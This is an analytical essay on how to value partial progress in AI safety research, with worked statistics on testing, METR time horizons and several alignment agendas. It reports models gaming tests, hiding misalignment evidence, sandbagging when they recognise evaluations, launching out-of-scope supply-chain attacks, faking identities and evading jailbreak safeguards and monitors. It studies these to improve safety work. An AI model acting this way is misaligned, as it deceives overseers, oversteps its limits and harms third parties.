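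- Weak-to-strong performance: the score of a large model, the student, that they train on the small model's answers, mistakes included.
- Strong ceiling performance: the score of the same large model when they train it on correct answers instead.

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 84% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 24 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, a PGR of 80%. A student that only copied its supervisor, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

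Burns and colleagues improved results on most of their 22 language tasks with a simple change to training that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), which used an image classifier at different stages of training as the supervisor, had less encouraging results. The student recovered a large share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own ceiling when that gap was small, but the share fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. The gap would be widest for a superintelligence supervised by humans. A theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. A student trained for too long starts to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

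PGR is still in use. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adopted it, and the August 2026 study of automated researchers used a closely related measure that replaces the ceiling with a perfect benchmark score.

A PGR of 80% does not necessarily mean that 80% of the risk is gone. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, of which the supervisor gets 600 right, the ceiling model 900 and the student 840. On ten of these questions a wrong answer is dangerous, and the supervisor gets all ten wrong while the ceiling model gets them right. The student can reach 840 and still get all ten wrong, which removes none of the danger. A student that gets those ten right but otherwise matches the supervisor removes all of the danger, yet its PGR is only 3.3%. The first case is a real concern because the supervisor gives the student bad labels on the questions it gets wrong.

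Researchers also need correct answers to calculate the ceiling. They don't have these for questions beyond human ability, so they can measure PGR only where people could have supervised the model themselves. Whether the result holds for harder questions is much the same issue that Greenblatt and Wentworth disagree about.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Someone who holds the threshold view can ignore most of the scale, but has to show that a system meets the threshold. This takes a lot of testing if the threshold is strict.

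Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out with 95% confidence any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

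| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.001 |

Demonstrating each extra nine of reliability, such as 99.99% instead of 99.9%, takes ten times as many trials. If the testers see one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. That rate would still mean about 100 failures in a million uses, which is acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for attempts to escape human control. Testing alone can't practically show that a system meets a standard like the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion hours, so engineers have to rely on understanding how the system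 works.

The trials also have to be independent. If 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and the result depends only on the scenario, the testers have only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1 in 100.

OpenAI ran a test large enough for this arithmetic when it compared GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the company's own coding tasks, OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts in 54,218 tasks as 34 flags for Astra (about 1 in 1,600) and 73 for Sol (about 1 in 740).

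On the graded view, Astra is a clear improvement because it cut severe flags by just over half. If the threshold is 1 severe flag in 1,000 tasks, Astra passes, with a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,200, and Sol fails. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, both fail, and Astra's rate would produce about 630 severe flags per million tasks. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, which the total doesn't show. Flags count only the misbehaviour that a monitor notices.

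### How the bar changes the verdict

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do also depends heavily on the chosen success threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes with a given probability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph* that METR measures the model's success rate on each task, fits a logistic curve and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

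On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Someone who wants an agent to work through a whole morning could judge it nearly ready from the first figure and far from ready from the second. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar does not address reliability at all, and that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. If we extend the curve through the two known points, the horizon falls to about two minutes at 95% and seven seconds at 99%. These estimates are only illustrative, since a few badly designed tasks could distort the curve at that end.

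A 50% threshold can still be right if, as with Leike's research assistant, the agent can try several times, someone can recognise a success, and failures do no lasting harm. These conditions often hold in programming, but an AI that might seize control can do lasting harm when it fails.

How testers define success matters as well. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimated 50% horizon depends on what METR does with those attempts:

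| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Measurement is difficult partly because the question is no longer only about ability. A model that finds the answer by exploiting a bug has shown skill, but it hasn't done what its developers intended.

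Estimates can be very uncertain even without cheating. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

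In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A handoff of alignment research would depend on this kind of judgement.

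OpenAI's figures for real research work give another example of a bar hiding progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports how often agents finished tasks without human intervention:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rates at least doubled at both lengths, but a 50% threshold would have counted all four results as failures. Progress looks even slower with a higher threshold. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

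### When a better result is not a safer model

Horizons measure ability, and a model has little reason to fake being able to do something. Alignment tests are harder to trust, because a model that is pursuing aims of its own has a reason to look safe. Karnofsky, in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, wishes the field were more like car safety, where engineers crash some test cars and get a good idea of what would happen on the road. He names four problems that make it different:

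- The Lance Armstrong problem: a model may have become better at hiding misbehaviour, like the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he was doping.
- The King Lear problem: a model may behave well while people are in control and differently once it has power over them, as Lear's daughters did.
- The lab mice problem: the systems that researchers most want to study do not exist yet, so they experiment on weaker ones.
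- The first contact problem: nobody knows what to expect from AI systems far beyond human ability.

Karnofsky expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, and it has already eased because researchers can now study deception in ordinary commercial models. METR mentions incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

The Lance Armstrong problem has become more pressing. Suppose auditors observe deception in 8% of tests, the developer changes the training, and the figure falls to 4%. The table lists three explanations for the drop.

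| | Actual rate of deception | Share that auditors detect | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| After, if the model is more honest | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| After, if it hides deception better | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| After, if it deceives more and hides it much better | 20% | 20% | 4% |

In its assessment of Sol, METR treats the model's fairly open misbehaviour as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's monitoring, since a company that catches these faults would probably also catch worse ones. METR says it could become more worried if future models have far fewer visible faults, because those models may have learned to evade detection. It adds that outsiders cannot settle this with the usual pre-release tests and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

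This reasoning risks ruling out any evidence of progress, because it can treat both many and few visible faults as bad news. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the detection rate separately, for instance by planting known faults in a model and counting how many the auditors find. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a similar exercise, an "auditing game" that compared ten methods of detecting models that deliberately underperform. If the detection rate were known, the 4% in the table would have only one explanation, at least for faults similar to the planted ones.

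Models are also getting better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI names it as a limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of it. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without mentioning it in its written reasoning. He suspects that evaluation awareness affected GPT-6.2 Astra's biology tests. OpenAI found very little progress since GPT-6 Astra in its own tests, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz's best guess is that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some tests, but this is speculation, and the tests may have measured different things.

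Evaluation awareness weakens the 3/*n* rule. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, whatever it would do in real use. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. The upper bound on the failure rate in that situation rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound.

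### Astra, Sol and attacks that nobody requested

According to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra passed OpenAI's test of scope without a single violation, and OpenAI based that test on a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of one of the company's cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

AISI's test in September, in which Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the models a security task in a simulation, with OpenAI's filters for cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often they completed an attack on software outside the task's scope:

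| Model | Runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. It improved on the older models in one way, by often asking for permission first, which they never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

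Part of the increase may reflect greater skill. The rate of completed attacks depends on how often a model tries and how often its attempts succeed. If a new model tries half as often as its predecessor but each attempt is five times as likely to succeed, it completes two and a half times as many attacks. An alignment gain can therefore be real but too small to offset the growth in ability. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since Astra also had a higher rate of unsanctioned activity in general, including creating fake identities to deceive developers.

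AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, since Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was not real. The true rate could be higher, because a model might behave better when it suspects a test, or lower, because it might attack more freely when it thinks nobody can be hurt. Such attacks also happen outside simulations. AISI has disclosed an incident during its own testing in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and it later examined why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

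The two test results are compatible. OpenAI's test resembled a failure OpenAI already knew about, and the gain did not carry over to AISI's scenario. OpenAI maintains that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, which could be true even if Astra is more likely to do so in AISI's scenario. AISI thinks that information from past incidents is valuable for finding related failures, but that a full assessment of a model also requires finding failures that no earlier model has had, which it calls an open technical question.

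### Which gains have lasted

The expected value of a safety gain depends on how long the gain lasts. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each new generation of models, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of surviving five. An agenda that removes 1 percentage point of risk from today's models would then remove an expected 0.33 points of risk from models five generations later, unless somebody repeats the work. If the chance per generation were 95%, it would remove 0.77 points.

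Some gains have lasted so far. Leike described one class of misbehaviour as close to zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and it stayed there over several releases. GPT-6.2 Astra kept most of its predecessor's alignment scores, though GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within scope. A method may also remain useful beyond the model it was developed on. In the study of automated researchers, the agents' training methods still worked on somewhat larger models, so a developer could apply them again to each new one. The increase in size was small, however, compared with the gap between today's systems and a superintelligence.

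The clearest growth has been in safeguards against misuse. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that this happened over several generations of models, so the gains built on one another.

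AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and protection varied widely between companies. Someone who counts only a model that nobody can jailbreak as success would say the safeguards had achieved nothing. But safeguards that take several hours to get past will stop people who give up after an hour, and they give a company more time to notice those who keep trying.

Those gains are not secure either. In February 2026, two months after publishing the 40-fold figure, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development and had to adjust the model's refusals. AISI also studied removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available biology models. This safeguard worked well on the models as released but did not necessarily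 survive further training.

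## Which view fits which research agendas

The value of a safeguard depends on who attacks it, and the value of partial progress depends on the agenda. Nobody has to hold the binary, graded or threshold view about the whole field, because each can be right about some agendas. Four questions help to decide which one fits:

1. Does one gap void the whole result?
2. Will an adversary or an optimizer search for that gap?
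3. Can people use an unfinished result?
4. Does the benefit come only after people extend trust to the system?

The graded view fits when people can use an unfinished result without first having to trust the system, because the benefits then arrive gradually. If the benefit comes only when someone trusts the system, for example by letting it do research unsupervised, it jumps at some level of progress. The binary view fits if a single gap ruins the result and something will search for that gap, because the jump then comes close to completion. The threshold view fits better if most gaps are harmless or nobody is looking for them, because the jump can then come much earlier.

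### What agendas aim at

Arb Research's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives most agendas a "target case", meaning how hard alignment would be in the situations where the agenda aims to help. In the easiest case, labelled "average" in most entries, a model's written reasoning is honest and dangerous abilities are harder to achieve than alignment. In the worst case, AI systems commonly seek power, can deceive people without any practice and hide messages in ordinary text. "Pessimistic" covers everything in between.

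An agenda's target case describes the situation it is meant to handle, which doesn't determine how much partial success is worth. AI control, for instance, assumes that early advanced systems are misaligned and trying to get around safety measures. The reviewers label it worst-case, but a control method that prevents half of all sabotage attempts still removes some risk. The labels are also the reviewers' best guesses after about two hours of work per entry, and a reader reported that one entry listed papers under invented titles.

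### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations, who target the worst case, look for mathematical definitions of ideas such as agency, optimisation and abstraction. Arb Research describes a path in which these researchers work out what it means for any agent to be aligned, identify what is impossible and what is necessary, and eventually design AI systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves.

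The binary view fits designs for an AI that rewrites itself many times, because one flaw in the underlying theory could pass to every successor, and people would have to trust the design before they gained anything from it.

Some researchers have a more modest goal. Alex Altair corrected the entry on his work in *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, saying that the work was not intended to "solve" most of the listed problems. He wants to understand them better so that other people can avoid them, postpone them or solve them more effectively. He also suggested replacing the label "worst-case" with "pessimistic". On his account, an unfinished result has value if another agenda can use it, which is Wentworth's condition for side problems.

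Suppose a group has a 3% chance of finding a complete theory that would remove 5 percentage points of risk. It also has a 30% chance of a partial result that raises another agenda's chance of removing 5 points from 20% to 22%. The complete theory is worth 0.15 points in expectation and the partial result 0.03, so an evaluator who ignores partial results misses little of the total value. If the chance of a complete theory is only 0.3%, the theory is worth 0.015 points in expectation, and the partial result accounts for two thirds of the total.

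### Guaranteed safe AI

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes programmes that try to design AI systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a known probability. Such a guarantee needs a precise statement of what the system may do, a mathematical model of its surroundings and a proof that a computer can check.

The UK's research funding agency ARIA runs a programme of this kind called Safeguarded AI. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that allows an action only if it can prove the action is safe.

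The binary view fits a gatekeeper well because a dangerous AI behind it would look for any channel that the proof doesn't cover, and people benefit only if they trust the gatekeeper enough to run the AI. If there are 20 channels, each with an independent 95% chance of being secure, the chance that all 20 are secure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, so he saw much less value in paying a team to build specialised ones. He wanted to expand the programme's tools for writing and checking proofs instead. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), his successor, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

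Success is graded under the new plan. Ammann wants to make progress on "scope", the kinds of system that people can model and verify, and on "scale", from toy examples to software that survives real use and attack. A 2026 funding call on the page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is for the most ambitious security-critical systems that people can verify today. Dalrymple's main example was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often communicate over the internet.

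Each proof still has to cover every case, but a verified firewall can protect a power grid even if the waterworks' firewall is unverified. If 20 separate installations each have a 95% chance of being secure, 19 will be secure on average, which gives 95% of the benefit. With a gatekeeper, the same quality of work gave a 36% chance of any benefit. But the total benefit is probably smaller than a working gatekeeper's, because secure infrastructure doesn't contain a misaligned AI.

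A proof also guarantees only what its specification states. Ammann notes that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. If there is a 30% chance that a specification leaves out something essential, even a flawless proof gives at most a 70% chance of safety from the intended danger.

### Debate and other scalable oversight

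Scalable oversight means helping people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge alone. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Its supporters hope that true claims are easier to argue for convincingly than false ones, which would let people get trustworthy work from debaters they don't trust.

Arb Research lists three aims for debate: helping people supervise strong agents, making an AI's explanations match its real reasoning, and exposing failures that do not appear in normal use. It calls these aims "necessary but probably not sufficient" for safe AI with human-level general ability. Debate is therefore one of the agendas whose value depends on others succeeding too.

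The threshold view fits the main use of debate, which is to let people accept work they cannot check. This use has the largest benefit, but it requires debate to be reliable enough to trust. If debate only raises a person's accuracy on hard questions from 60% to 70%, it can still help immediately as advice. Developers would probably also use debate in training and reward the AI for winning. This would push the AI to find false claims that judges believe, so debate could fail even if it does well on ordinary questions.

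The required detection rate may be well below 100% if catching the AI once is enough to stop it. Suppose a scheming AI needs five acts of sabotage to reach its goal, and supervisors have an independent 50% chance of catching each one. If they shut the AI down the first time they catch it, its chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the AI needs only one act, its chance is 50%. The required detection rate therefore depends on how much damage one undetected act can do and on whether people act on what they find.

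Weak-to-strong supervision has a lower target, the average case. According to its entry, success includes learning where supervision fails as models become more capable. That knowledge is useful even if the method never works for a superintelligence, because it can show developers where to stop.

### Robustness against two kinds of attacker

Adversarial inputs are prompts, images or other data designed to make a model misbehave. Some researchers try to make the model itself resist them, while others surround it with filters and monitors. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes success for such safeguards as preventing harm "even if the core model has vulnerabilities", and gives the average case as the target.

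Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. It adds that nobody has fully solved adversarial robustness.

The same safeguard can fit two different views, depending on who is attacking it. The table compares someone who tries one harmful request with someone who makes 500 independent attempts.

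| Attempts that the safeguard blocks | Chance of success with 1 attempt | Chance with 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 5% |

The graded view fits safeguards against casual misuse, where raising the share of blocked attempts from 90% to 99% prevents nine out of ten of the attempts that would have succeeded. The same improvement does almost nothing against the persistent attacker, who starts to fail regularly only when the safeguard lets through fewer than about one attempt in 500. As the number of attempts an attacker can make increases, the block rate needed to make them fail regularly approaches 100%, and the success curve approaches the binary one.

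Suppose that, without safeguards, casual misuse would cause 1 point of risk and persistent attackers would cause 4. Blocking 90% of attempts removes 0.9 points. Going from 90% to 99% removes only 0.1 more, but going from 99% to 99.9% removes another 2.4. An evaluator who considers only casual users would stop at 90%, and one who extrapolates from the small gain between 90% and 99% would stop at 99% and miss the largest reduction in risk.

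Limiting the number of attempts can make the problem more graded. If a company closes an account after ten blocked requests, a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts leaves a persistent attacker with about a 10% chance of success instead of 99.3%. This works only if the attacker can't open more accounts. Persistent and casual attackers also aren't fully separate, because one persistent person can publish a jailbreak that many casual users copy. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so these figures, which assume independent attempts, probably overstate how well the safeguard works.

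### Interpretability's two aims

Some interpretability researchers want to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and others want partial tools that are useful now. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues for complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He says that if people know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working on future models, and they are at least more likely to notice before it fails.

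Gao points to progress. A 2022 explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models built specially to be easier to interpret. But he says every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of understanding devised so far. Researchers therefore use weaker tests, and Gao measures progress by the strictest test a technique can pass.

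A commenter doubted that full understanding is possible, because being certain of even one answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that could make the answer wrong. The binary view fits interpretability when the aim is that kind of certainty. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for explanations that are merely more robust, his aim is hard to distinguish from the search for partial tools. In that case, a failed attempt at complete understanding could still produce better tools, and an evaluator should give it some credit.

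Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says the team now prefers work it can test on today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which sets out the new approach, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in the company's existing tests, but mainly because it recognised the tests and behaved well in them. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They corrected a very misleading result without a full account of how the model works. If Leike's figure of essentially zero for the same model came from similar tests, it may also be too low.

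The graded view fits tools that detect only some of a model's concepts, and only some of the time. Wiblin's summary of a July 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help people "muddle through", together with other techniques. If a warning sign is among the readable concepts and occurs on three independent occasions, the tool has a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once, but if it is among the other 10%, the tool never catches it. The overall chance therefore approaches 90% as occasions accumulate, and reading more concepts raises this limit. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants "a portfolio of different things" that each add some confidence.

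This changes if developers train a model to satisfy the tool. Training could move dangerous reasoning into the 10% that the tool cannot read, and improving the tool further would help only until the model adapted. Another commenter on Gao's post thinks this limits how useful partial tools can become, and expects the limit to be higher for complete understanding.

Somani takes a middle position in *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). He rejects global guarantees for large models as unachievable, but wants exact guarantees for narrow sets of inputs. In his comparison with web browsers, nobody can prove that Chrome will never crash, but engineers can prove that particular routines handle memory safely. Each proof would be all or nothing, but the proofs could gradually cover more of the model's behaviour. ARIA's new plan combines the two views in the same way.

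### Deliberately misaligned test models

In AI safety research, a "model organism" is a model given a fault on purpose, for example to test auditors. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a study in which some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others, who did not know the goal, practised extracting it. Such work succeeds if researchers learn which methods reveal a hidden goal.

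A related agenda studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it behave badly much more generally. For Arb Research, success means being able to predict, detect and prevent this effect. The agenda targets a pessimistic case.

The graded view fits model organisms because each one can provide useful evidence, and nobody has to trust the faulty model. One good example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Studying several can also improve audits. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and an audit that never gives false alarms finds nothing. The table shows how much this result should lower their estimate.

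| Share of hidden goals that audits catch | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 40% | 13% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 80% | 5% |

Each improvement makes a clean audit more reassuring, but if the company releases models only when the chance is 5% or lower, only the last improvement affects its decision. Success in research can be graded even when the decision it informs has a threshold, so an estimate should include which decisions the research is likely to change.

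The main doubt about model organisms is whether results from them apply to ordinary models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that model organisms are so artificial that researchers may end up studying quirks that don't generalise, and it therefore asks for a stronger justification for such projects. Critics of deception tests similarly call the scenarios "artificial and contrived". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having a hidden goal, and audits catch 80% of planted goals. If audits caught natural goals equally well, a clean audit would lower that chance to 5%. If there is a 50% chance that audits catch no natural goals, a clean audit lowers it only to 13%.

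### The verdicts

| Agenda and use | Does one gap void it? | Will something search for the gap? | Usable unfinished? | Trust needed first? | Fitting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations: complete design | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Binary |
| Agent foundations: insights for other agendas | No | No | Yes, if they fit | No | Graded |
| Guaranteed safe AI: gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Binary |
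| Guaranteed safe AI: separate verified systems | Only for that system | Yes | Yes | Only for that system | Graded |
| Debate and other scalable oversight | Depends on the damage | Yes | As advice | Yes, for the main benefit | Threshold |
| Robustness: casual misuse | No | No | Yes | No | Graded |
| Robustness: persistent attackers | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No | Close to binary |
| Interpretability: complete reverse engineering | Yes, for a guarantee | Yes, if the AI is scheming | As better tools | Yes | Binary |
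| Interpretability: partial tools | No | If developers train against them | Yes | No | Graded |
| Model organisms | No | No | Yes | No | Graded |

Which view fits a research agenda depends on how capable the AI is. A partial interpretability tool may be a useful check on a model that has no information about how the tool works, but a poor check if the model can analyze the tool and evade it. As AI improves, the binary view can therefore start to fit an agenda better than the graded view, even if the agenda's methods stay the same.

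### Solving a problem that matters little

The four questions show the shape of an agenda's success curve, but not how much risk the agenda would remove if it succeeded completely. Impact measures, for example, could succeed completely and still remove little risk. An impact measure penalises an AI for side effects, often by comparing the results of its actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing. A cleaning robot with a good impact measure would not knock over a vase to finish sooner.

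Even with a perfect measure of side effects, people would still need to give the AI the right goals, since a penalty on side effects does not determine what the AI should do. Many valuable tasks also require large changes to the world, so a strict penalty may make the AI less useful. Competing companies would then have a reason to weaken or remove the penalty, especially if it also made the AI slower or more expensive.

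Christiano has a more basic concern about impact measures. He expects people to want AI systems that have a large impact, because they will want help with a complicated and rapidly changing world. Humans could then gradually lose control of the world even if no AI had a larger effect than its users intended. An impact measure is most useful when everyone has agreed not to transform the world with AI and the remaining danger is that someone does so by accident.

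Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 20%, and accidental side effects account for 2 percentage points of it. Five developers could cause such an accident, and each has an independent 80% chance of keeping the impact measure's penalty in place. If the penalty prevents the catastrophe only when all five keep it, it has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of working. A perfect impact measure would then remove about 0.7 points of risk. An agenda with a 20% chance of removing 5 points would be worth more, since it would remove 1 point in expectation.

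### Choosing the view that flatters the agenda

Researchers and companies can make their work look better by choosing a convenient view of success. A researcher with many small results has a reason to prefer the graded view. A researcher whose project is unlikely to succeed can take the binary view and dismiss other people's progress because only a complete solution counts. A company that wants to release a model can set the threshold just below the model's current score.

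People's views can closely match their work, as in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A commenter who was developing a theory of agency complained that much of the field had become "marginalist" and was no longer even trying to solve misalignment. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress comes from marginalist approaches, and another commenter expected these approaches to greatly reduce risk without ever "solving" alignment. People also choose their work according to what they think will help, so this match does not prove bias.

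Researchers would find it harder to redefine success afterwards if they wrote down the success curve before they began. They would state how much risk complete success would remove, what a half-finished result would be worth and to whom, how reliable the system has to be, and what evidence would make them stop. This is a partial remedy, since they could still be wrong.

Nanda's team learned something similar from its work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on them and found versions with a smaller approximation error. Eliminating the error would have been very valuable, but nobody knew how much a partial reduction was worth. The team learned more from tasks with a clear purpose. For example, it had predicted that classifiers based on the technique would cope better with unfamiliar data, but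 this was mostly false. The team then made the technique a lower priority, though it still considers it useful for discovering unexpected things inside models.

The team now recommends a "proxy task", an objective test whose result would change people's minds about progress toward the real goal. For open-ended exploration, it recommends a time limit set in advance, at most one extension, and a review with someone outside the project. It aims to know within two weeks whether a direction looks promising. Researchers who explore freely may still choose their proxy task after seeing the results, which could make their progress look better than it is.

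Tests can also distort research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if people judge interpretability by its performance on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever passes those tests, even if it produces little understanding. Gao describes the opposite problem, in which researchers avoid stricter tests because their results would look no more impressive than earlier ones. Stating a success curve in advance helps in both cases because the curve can include zero benefit. For example, researchers who seek complete understanding can say at the start that they expect no practical benefit for ten years. Funders can then judge the project as a gamble, and the researchers cannot later claim that a small practical benefit was what they had planned.

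Plans sometimes have to change, but ARIA's move from a gatekeeper to separate verified systems also made success easier to claim, because partial results now count. ARIA published its reasons and redirected £18 million, so outsiders can judge whether the change was justified. They should also re-estimate the benefit, because the estimate for a gatekeeper that contains a dangerous AI does not apply to a set of secure firewalls.

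Funders can also ask for an estimate under each of the three views. If a project beats its competitors under all three, the choice of view does not affect the decision. If it wins only under the view its researchers prefer, the funder should ask them to defend their answers to the four questions before comparing estimates.
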